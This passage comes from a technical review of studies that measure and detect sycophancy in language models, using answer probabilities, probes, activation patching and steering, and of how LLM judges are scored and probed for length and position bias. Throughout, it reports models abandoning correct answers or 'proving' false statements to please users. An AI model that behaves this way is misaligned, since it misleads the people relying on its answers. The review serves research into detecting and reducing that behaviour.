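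They also checked whether the models' stated probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule. If a model gives an outcome a 50% chance and considers a piece of evidence 80% likely if the outcome occurs and 20% likely if it doesn't, the evidence should raise the 50% to 80%. A model that says 60% has moved too little, and a user's opinion that pushes it to 70% brings it closer to the right figure. In the experiments, sycophancy usually increased the error when models had over-reacted to the evidence and reduced it when they had under-reacted. A sycophantic shift can therefore improve an estimate by accident, which is a reason not to measure sycophancy by accuracy alone.

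### How firmly the model held its answer

Many studies just count how often a model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why this count is ambiguous. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and read the probabilities of the option letters with and without a suggestion. In their method,

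firmness = ln p₀(own answer) − ln p₀(suggested answer)

push = firmness − [ln p₁(own answer) − ln p₁(suggested answer)]

Suppose a user's message lowers a model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises its probability for "Sydney" from 0.1 to 0.4. The firmness, which is the natural log of the initial ratio between the two probabilities, is 2.08. The push, which is the drop in that log ratio, is 1.86, so the model keeps its answer. A model that began with 0.5 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney" has a firmness of only 0.51, and the same push would change its answer. Counting changed answers would make only the first model look resistant, although the user influenced both equally.

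Other details of the prompt can change a model's answer in ways that look like sycophancy. Naming an option may raise its probability even if nobody endorses it, so Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that mentions the option without endorsing it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) showed each question with its two answers in both orders because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A. In conversations, a model may change its answer simply because it has to answer twice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this by replaying the conversation with only the user's line of pressure removed.

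Yao and colleagues found that every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt, and moved further when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. When the user objected to a stated answer, base models largely kept it, while every post-trained model gave it up more often. If the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned high-probability answers nearly as often as low-probability ones, so the log-probability of the first answer is then a poor predictor of whether the model will keep it.

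The finding about professors seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters and found that a user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. But it varied only the expertise that users claimed, whereas the unreliable sources in the later study got things wrong "almost every time". It also counted final answers, which can stay the same when the probabilities change.

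On average, the models in that study agreed with a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. That figure includes answers the opinion didn't change, since a model guessing at random among the four options would agree 25% of the time.

### Token confidence in proofs of false statements

A long proof has no option letters to compare, but the model's token probabilities might be lower when it argues for something false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *BrokenMath*. They used a language model to turn competition problems from 2025 into plausible false statements, had an expert check them, and asked eleven models to prove the 501 statements. GPT-5, the best of the eleven, produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the statements, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so for 55.5%.

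Three scores for Qwen3-4B use the 20 most probable tokens at each position. They are the average entropy, a confidence score, and the same confidence score over the last tenth of the proof. The confidence score is the negative average log-probability of all 20 tokens. It rises when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With two tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

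Sycophantic proofs had slightly lower confidence and higher entropy on average, but the distributions overlapped too much for the scores to detect sycophancy reliably. All three scores had AUROCs at least 9% below that of the confidence Qwen3-4B stated in words. Stated confidence was also a limited signal, with AUROCs of at most 0.75 across five models.

The direction of the signal also varied by model. Qwen3-4B stated higher confidence in its sycophantic proofs, although its token confidence was lower for them. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated lower confidence in its sycophantic proofs, and GPT-OSS-120B's stated confidence barely differed between sycophantic and other proofs. A rule that flags low stated confidence would therefore help detect sycophancy in DeepSeek-V3.1, but would tend to flag the wrong proofs in Qwen3-4B.

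Some of these proofs may be sincere mistakes. GPT-5 tried to prove 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original proof problem, but 47.2% when it couldn't. Petrov and colleagues argue that the behaviour is sycophantic because Qwen3-4B attempted to prove the opposite statement in 97.7% of cases when asked to. This is weak evidence that the model knew which statements were false, since a model that had no idea might also follow both instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides better evidence. It tried to prove false statements less often, by 34.4 percentage points, when told to check the problem first, so it could evidently find many of the flaws when asked to look for them.

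### Following the opinion through the layers

Researchers with access to the activations can compare how a model processes a question with and without a user's wrong opinion in the prompt. Wang and colleagues did this by applying the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the early layers, neither run strongly favoured the correct answer or the user's. The runs diverged around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's answer was dominant from about layer 19 when the opinion was included.

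In Wang and colleagues' trace, the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the run with the opinion, so the opinion seems to have prevented the usual preference from forming. This differs slightly from their description of the opinion as overriding what the model has learned.

The logit lens can detect an opinion only once it favours a particular answer token. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for earlier effects in the same model using activation patching. They took the activation at the last prompt token from a run without the opinion, copied it into the same layer of a run with the opinion, and let the remaining layers finish. With Δ as the logit of the correct answer minus that of the user's answer, the effect is

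recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect.

Recovery began to rise around layer 12. For comparison, they changed the correct letter by swapping two option labels, with no opinion in the prompt. Patching then had almost no effect before layer 17, which is also where the logit lens first showed the answer. The opinion therefore influenced the model about five layers before it became visible as a preferred answer.

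Chen and colleagues traced the early effect to a small set of attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Linear probes on these heads could identify the answer the user had suggested, but not the correct one. Disabling a few heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and hardly affected accuracy on questions that didn't include a user's opinion. More heads carried the signal in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

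Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for free-form trivia questions, so they weren't just tracking option letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. A detector trained on prompts where the user states an opinion may therefore miss cases where the model changes its answer because the user merely expresses doubt.

Chen and colleagues analysed these heads only on questions where the model gave in to the user, so their results don't show whether the heads behave differently when it resists. A probe on the heads might therefore detect only that the user has stated an opinion, which is already plain from the prompt.

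### Probes for giving in

A probe for sycophancy needs examples in which the user applies the same pressure but the model responds differently. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answer TruthfulQA questions, then expressed mild doubt about the answers. They labelled a case sycophantic if the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and non-sycophantic if it kept the correct answer.

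In Gemma-3-4B, a linear probe on the residual stream separated the two groups with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Probes on individual attention heads did well for only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers.

The residual-stream probe was accurate but of little use for changing the models' behaviour. Before any intervention, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 51.7%. Steering the residual stream along the probe's direction changed these rates to 41.2% and 44.2%, while steering selected attention heads reduced them to 34.4% and 25.0%. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that was the size, steering attention heads reduced Gemma's abandoned answers from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement in Llama was much larger.

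Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction that earlier researchers had found. Steering Gemma along the truthfulness direction made its answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often it gave in to users. The similarity between the two directions averaged −0.22 across attention heads. A probe trained to detect correct answers is therefore a poor substitute for one trained to detect sycophancy.

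Some reported probe accuracies don't deserve much weight. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of its residual-stream probe on Gemma 2 as 100% in one paragraph and around 60% in another.

### Yielding or the wording of agreement?

When models give in to the user, they often write phrases such as "You are absolutely correct" or "My apologies", so a probe could reach high accuracy just by detecting these words. This is a serious possibility because the heads that best predicted sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B attended especially to the user's doubt and to the model's own apologetic phrases.

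A model can apologise without giving in, though. In one example, Gemma apologised and wrongly changed its answer to say that *Stegosaurus* and *T. rex* lived closer in time than *T. rex* and humans. After the researchers steered its attention heads, it wrote almost the same apology but kept the correct answer, so the steering changed more than the polite wording, at least in that case.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tried to limit such shortcuts when they built their datasets. They studied factual sycophancy, where a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it, and opinion sycophancy, where it first stays neutral and then adopts the user's view. In both cases, the user pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations with the same average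 length. These are the AUROCs of linear probes on the residual stream:

| Training data | Gemma-3-12B, factual test | Gemma-3-12B, opinion test | Llama-3.1-8B, factual test | Llama-3.1-8B, opinion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on either kind of sycophancy detects that kind with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Its AUROC falls by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama when it is tested on the other kind. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds in much the same way and Llama represents them more separately.

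The last row matters more for detection because it shows that a single linear probe trained on both kinds does as well in Llama as two specialised ones. The poor transfer is therefore a reason to train on both kinds, but it doesn't mean an evaluator needs two detectors.

The probes read the activation at the end of the model's reply, after the text has revealed whether the model gave in. Their high AUROCs therefore don't show that the activations reveal more than the conversation does. Baez and colleagues also acknowledge that the two groups of conversations probably still differ in subtle ways unrelated to sycophancy, and a probe could have learned those differences instead.

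A probe that detects only the wording of agreement should treat sycophantic agreement the same as genuine agreement, where the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed a direction for each kind of agreement from nine datasets. The directions were similar in early layers, began to diverge at around layer 10 and had a cosine similarity of about 0.07 by layer 25. The later layers therefore represent the two kinds differently, but perhaps only because the user's claims are false in one and true in the other. A probe for truth could distinguish them without detecting any influence from the user.

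*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found that sycophantic and genuine agreement occupied different parts of the activation space. Their overlap at layer 8 was 0.153, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same data. However, the direction the researchers used to reduce sycophancy pointed almost equally into both parts. An activation's position along that direction would therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement poorly, even though steering along it mostly reduced the sycophantic kind.

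A sycophancy detector may also be responding to tone. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite responses step by step into seven levels of sycophancy, and kept only features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that rose steadily with the level. Politeness, hedging and length changed much less across the levels than a judge's sycophancy ratings did, so the features probably track more than style. But the model was instructed to sound more or less sycophantic, so the features may not detect a model that quietly changes its answer under pressure.

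### Sycophancy during reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may begin correctly and then give in to the user's wrong suggestion partway through. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) looked for the sentences where this happens in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each conversation included a personal story and then a science question with a wrong suggestion. The models had answered the same questions correctly more than half the time without this pressure.

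To measure a sentence's effect, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before the sentence and 20 from just after it:

importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with the sentence

If 16 of the 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 4 are correct with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance passes a threshold, normally 0.5. This label is a better target for the probe than polite wording because it depends on how the sentence affects the final answer.

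The next table compares linear probes with a classifier based on word frequencies, using a lower threshold of 0.2. Both scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Model | Probe | Text classifier | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
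| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The Llama result is the best evidence here that a probe can detect more than wording, but word frequencies are a weak baseline because they ignore word order. An activation at the end of a sentence can reflect word order and the whole conversation. A language model trained to read the full text up to that point would be a fairer baseline.

The probes didn't read Falcon's state-space components, which process text differently from attention. Duszenko suggests that the signal may be there, but no experiment tested this.

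Duszenko also argues that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning instead of being settled by the prompt. The Llama results fit this account, with probe accuracy rising from 55.1% at the end of the prompt to 72.9% at the anchor. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 76.8%, so about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was present before any reasoning.

Output probabilities can also track this process. After each sentence the model wrote, Duszenko added "the answer is" and measured the log-ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and wrongly suggested tidal waves as part of an answer about plate boundaries. The log-ratio fell from +5.4 to −2.4 at the sentence where the model cited this story as a reason to agree. *Good Arguments Against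 the People Pleasers* (2026) makes a similar measurement inside the model, using the tuned lens to compare the logits of the two answers at successive stages of reasoning.

### Few direct comparisons with token probabilities

Most of these studies compare probes with text classifiers, judges or other probes. Very few compare them with token probabilities, and none of the probe studies described here tests a probe against the shift in log-odds on the same cases.

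In Duszenko's experiment, a small neural network using Llama's activations explained 74% of the variance in the log-ratio of the probabilities of the correct answer and the user's answer, and a linear model explained 46%. But an evaluator with token probabilities can compute that ratio directly. The experiment shows that activations contain much of this output signal, but it does not show whether the ratio would identify sycophantic anchors as well as the probe does.

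*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) is unusual in including perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, among its baselines for detecting sycophancy. Another baseline measures how much repeated answers vary, but every answer is sampled from the prompt that contains the user's opinion, so a model that agrees with the user every time would look perfectly consistent.

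A proper comparison would measure how much activations improve predictions over a baseline that uses the shift in log-odds and the text of the conversation on the same cases. It should include cases where the model apologises but keeps its answer, and cases where it gives in without apologising. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) already computes a suitable output score, the change in the logit margin between the answer that agrees with the user and the one that doesn't.

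For now, the shift in log-odds is the better-supported choice when the evaluator can run the prompt twice and knows which answers to compare. It needs no training labels and directly measures the user's influence. Probes are more useful when only one run is available or the reply is long and open-ended, but an evaluator should first check that they beat a good classifier given the same text.

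## How do judges grade responses from each signal?

Developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade a response instead of reading signals from the model that wrote it. The judge either scores one response on a scale or chooses between two. An evaluator can also read the judge's activations and output log-probabilities as it produces its verdict, just as with a model writing an answer. The target is different, though, because most of the labels are human preferences or ratings, so a high score here means agreement with people.

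### Three ways to read a verdict

Suppose a judge has to rate a response from 1 to 5, and its next-token probabilities are 0.2 for "3", 0.5 for "4" and 0.3 for "5". The simplest method is to sample one token, but then the same response can score 3, 4 or 5 depending on the run. Taking the most probable token always gives 4, but it ignores the other two probabilities.

The probability-weighted score uses all of them:

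score = Σ s · p(s) = 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text with a language model, multiplies each possible score by the probability the judge gives it and adds the results. If a response gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, its weighted score is 3.7. Another response can have the same most probable score, 4, but rank higher because its weighted score is higher. A related method, used by some verifiers of mathematical reasoning, asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

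The third option is a probe, which reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the judge writes its rating. Unlike the other two methods, a probe usually needs labels.

### Ties and unstable scores

Sampled scores are a weak baseline because they vary from one sample to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) had 12 judges each rate every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response only 70% to 80% of the time, and two of the smaller judges did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

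Ties are also common. On a five-point scale, a Llama 3 judge with 70 billion parameters gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs. It scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and lower in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which the judge scored GPT-4's preferred response lower rose to 11.7%.

The next table gives each method's average accuracy across ten sets of response pairs, with ties between scores on the ten-point scale broken at random. Girrbach and colleagues trained these probes on a separate collection of preference pairs, and only for the three smaller judges.

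| Judge | Score from 1 to 10 | Probability of "yes" | Weighted score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 | – |

Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't follow prompts that asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no", so its probabilities gave no usable score. Its figures near zero therefore don't mean that it rated the worse responses higher.

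For Phi-4, the weighted score does as well as the probe and needs no labels. Weighted scores work badly for Qwen3 14B, but the probe and the probability of "yes" both do better. So the probe beats every output score for only one of the three judges, Prometheus.

Probes did worse than the weighted score at predicting ratings of single responses. For Phi-4, the probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for the weighted score. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training the probe to separate preferred from rejected responses pushes its scores towards the extremes.

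Probability-weighted scores also work with some closed models. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, using the four levels of the UK's national research assessment. The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average for each department. The weighted scores correlated more strongly with these averages than scores from the other methods did in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 fields contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over ordinary scores was slight.

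For one article, the log-probabilities were −0.003 for a score of 3, −5.753 for 2 and −9.878 for 4. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005, and give a weighted score of 2.997. This is practically the same as a grade of 3, but it can still break a tie with another article that received a 3. Repeating an identical query sometimes changed the probabilities, in one case from 82% to 92% for the same score, so weighting doesn't make a hosted model's scores fully repeatable.

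Asking the model to state a percentage for each level worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of its replies gave the same four numbers (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%). When it directly graded the articles that had received those numbers, it gave over 90% of them a 3.

### Contrast pairs, combined layers and small readers

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, designed a probe for choosing between two responses. The judge reads both, and the prompt then ends in one of two ways, stating either that Choice 1 is better or that Choice 2 is. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the final "1" and "2", and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages over the dataset, then

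P(Choice 1 is better) = sigmoid(w · [(h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂)])

Taking the difference cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between the tokens "1" and "2". Neither step removes a bias towards longer responses, because the stated choice is the longer response in one prompt and the shorter one in the other.

Maiya and colleagues found w by logistic regression on human labels and also, without labels, by taking the direction along which the differences vary most. Farquhar and colleagues used the second method when they tested unsupervised truth probes. As with those probes, the most prominent difference between two responses may not be their quality.

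The experiments covered 15 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on three datasets of text quality and three of common-sense reasoning. The label-free probes beat prompting in all but one test case, which involved the smallest model. This result is stronger than most in this area because the probes' advantage can't come from labels, and because the prompting baseline already used token probabilities averaged over both orders of the responses. Probes trained on labels did better still.

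LAGER, a 2025 method from Lai, Zheng and colleagues, combines the two signals. It merges the logits of the score tokens from many layers, not only the last, into one score without changing the judge's weights. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports that this improved the correlation with human scores for single responses, and that the middle-to-upper layers agreed with people better than the final layer did.

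*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents INSPECTOR, which uses probes to judge responses with less compute. A small frozen model, such as Qwen3-1.7B, processes a solution to a maths or science problem, and a classifier predicts its score from the model's activations. Logistic regression on activations averaged over all tokens, one of the simplest setups, was usually the most effective.

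The classifiers reached F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of roughly 50% to 60% at predicting a rating from 1 to 5, and 80% to 90% at separating good solutions from poor ones. Prompting the same small models for a rating usually gave F1 scores more than 20 points lower. But the training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, so INSPECTOR learns to imitate another judge, including its mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether small models can recognise what people would consider a good solution.

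### When the longer answer is worse

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the largest of these studies, covering 64 open-weight evaluators with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Fifty of them form the main panel of judges. The study's central test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking response in each pair follows the instruction less well.

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so Mukherjee and Sitaram presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, an answer given a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second gets an average of 0.55. With this correction, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Without it, agreement was 48.3%, because the preference for one position had partly hidden the preference for longer answers. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the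 easy part of LLMBar.

They then trained two probes for each judge. The lens probe uses the logit lens to read the judge's preference between the two answers at every layer and learns one weight per layer. It was right 75.8% of the time. The residual-stream probe compresses the activations to 48 numbers and was right 84.6% of the time. An unweighted average of the preference over all layers was right 46.1% of the time, so the gain came from training on labels as well as access to the layers.

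Answer length may explain these results. Always choosing the shorter answer gives an accuracy of about 80% in this dataset, so a probe that had learned only to measure length could look like an excellent judge.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed the part of each probe's input that these features could predict. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6% for the residual-stream probe, and from 75.8% to 61.0% for the lens probe. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7% and 50.0%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe was right 68.4% of the time and the verdict 48.2%.

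These controls are convincing evidence that the activations contain information about quality beyond the nine features. Still, almost half of the residual-stream probe's lead over guessing came from those features, since removing them reduced the lead from 34.6 points to 18.6. Other surface features could explain some of the remaining lead.

### Eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other sets of response pairs. The table shows the 50 judges' average accuracy on each set, with the sets ordered by how well a rule trained only on length predicts the human label.

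| Benchmark | Length-only rule | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
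| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beats the one-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 0.117 on average. But the probe uses both orders, and an evaluator can average the verdict over both orders without labels. Against that fairer baseline, the probe's average gain is about 0.07, and it scores lower on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

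The gain is larger on benchmarks where length predicts the label better. The rank correlation is 0.90 whether the gain is measured against the one-order verdict or the both-orders verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend using the length-only rule to decide whether a probe is worth training. They suggest a provisional cut-off of 0.75 and advise others to recheck it on their own data.

This advice is useful, but the correlation is not evidence that probes recover better judgement. Activations contain information about length, so a probe trained on labels that length predicts will do well just by using length. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features predict the label 98% of the time, and a probe with their influence removed scored only 0.086 above the shuffled-label control.

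The JudgeBench result also conflicts with an earlier one. Girrbach and colleagues report accuracies of 0.88 to 0.90 on JudgeBench for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, using probes trained on other data. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, which were trained on JudgeBench itself, averaged 0.548. Girrbach and colleagues show the judge one response at a time, while Mukherjee and Sitaram show it both, but this difference doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

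### Grading one answer at a time

If probes help mainly by correcting a preference for longer answers, they should help less when the judge sees only one answer and scores it against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of human-rated responses in Indian languages, with 80 ratings in each. The probes had no advantage. On one set, the correlation with human ratings was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probes. On the other, it was 0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for the probes.

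They treat this as confirmation of their account, but it is weak confirmation because the judges' own scores had no relation to the human ratings either. If the judges couldn't assess these responses at all, a probe had nothing to recover, whatever the format.

LAGER did improve the scoring of single answers, which suggests that length bias isn't the only reason to use a judge's internal signals. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that these signals help whenever the error enters at the output stage. Such errors include a preference for longer answers and badly calibrated probabilities for the score tokens, as with Qwen3 14B's weighted scores.

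### Changing the verdict from inside

Mukherjee and Sitaram also altered the activations of 41 judges. Copying in an activation from a run with the two answers swapped could change the verdict starting about 58% of the way through the layers (the median), but the logit lens did not reveal the final verdict until about 91%. In sycophancy experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion also affected the model several layers before the logit lens could detect it.

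Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing a single "length" subspace from the activations eliminated the preference for longer answers. But agreement with the human labels did not improve, so the bias had not been hiding a sound verdict. Better verdicts still required a trained probe.

### The same labels for every method

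Because the probe had the advantage of labels, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran comparisons that gave every method the same labelled examples. The first used 256 labels, six judges and four benchmarks. The lens probe's average accuracy was 0.682, compared with 0.581 for the majority of five sampled verdicts and 0.617 for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. The probe was more accurate only on LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was level with the other methods or slightly worse.

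This comparison is uneven because in practice only the probe used the 256 labels. A majority vote and a fixed prompt cannot learn from them.

Fine-tuning is a fairer opponent because it does learn from the labels. These are the results for four judges with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights:

| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without training | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.550 |
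| Lens probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 | 0.724 |

On average, LoRA fine-tuning improved the judges about twice as much as the probe did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the probe made the judges worse, while fine-tuning improved them. These results favour fine-tuning the judge when a developer is able to.

In a separate comparison, a lens probe with 41 parameters beat full fine-tuning, which could change all 23.6 billion weights of Mistral-Small-24B. After training on 3,349 labels, the probe was right on 75.3% of 590 test pairs and the fine-tuned judge on 65.9%, compared with 70.0% for the original judge. But fine-tuning made this judge worse, mainly on safety, and Mukherjee and Sitaram used default fine-tuning settings. They rightly don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

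Maiya and colleagues report that their supervised probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on all three sizes of Gemma 2, given the same number of examples. The contrast-pair design may partly explain this, since it removes much of the irrelevant variation before training. They expect fine-tuning to overtake probes once there are enough labels.

The choice of method can matter a lot when a judge's verdicts become training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5B model on LLMBar preferences labelled in three ways. The model chose the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs when trained on a 7B judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. However, there were only 80 test pairs, and the probe's labels improved accuracy by less than 3 points on RewardBench 2.

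### Expert ratings of summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied single responses with detailed expert ratings. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B graded 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark. For each of four criteria, the judges gave each summary a probability-weighted score from 1 to 5, rounded to the nearest whole number. Probes read the activation immediately before the rating, at layer 53 of more than 60.

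The measure of agreement with the experts is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. The target was the median rating of three experts, and the table gives results for 320 test summaries.

| Criterion | Gemma, own score | Gemma, probe | Qwen, own score | Qwen, probe |
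|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

These probes use the full activation. Haldar and colleagues also trained probes on a few dozen sparse-autoencoder features that were active more often for good or for bad summaries. The results were similar, and the probe for Gemma scored 0.558 on fluency. On consistency, Gemma's own score beat every probe, so activations aren't always the better source, even when the probe is trained on labels and the judge gets none.

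A judge that marked nearly every summary down for formatting could explain most of the rise in alpha on fluency from −0.419 to above 0.55, without the judge having recognized which summaries were fluent and reported the opposite. The experts gave about 91% of the training summaries a 4 or 5 for fluency, but the summaries are all in lower case and the judges' instructions asked for no formatting problems. If a judge lowers nearly every score for this reason, alpha can be strongly negative even when the judge ranks the summaries sensibly. The crowd workers who rated the same summaries also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39.

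Haldar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on the judge's five score probabilities, using the same expert labels as the probes. For fluency, this raised alpha to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, closing 82% and 71% of the gap between the judge's score and the probe on selected features. The probe's alpha is still higher by 0.178 for Gemma and 0.208 for Qwen. This remaining gap is the relevant evidence for activations, and it is much smaller than the difference in the table.

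Even the remainder could be partly an artefact of how the researchers split the data. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, each written by a different system, and the random split put summaries of the same article, and from the same system, on both sides. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variance in ratings, so a probe could predict ratings partly by identifying systems that the experts usually rated highly. Simple stylistic cues are an unlikely explanation, because a classifier given 13 surface features reached an alpha of only 0.138 at best, but activations can identify a system by subtler cues. Keeping all of each system's summaries on one side of the split would settle the question.

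### Ninety-five settings

*JudgeBreak* (2026) covers the widest range of material, with 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the preferred text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the strongest alternative. The alternatives were GPT-5.4 as a judge without examples, and reward models, which developers train on human preferences to give each response a single score. The probes were the best method in fewer than half of the settings (43 of 95), so their higher average comes from large wins in some of them.

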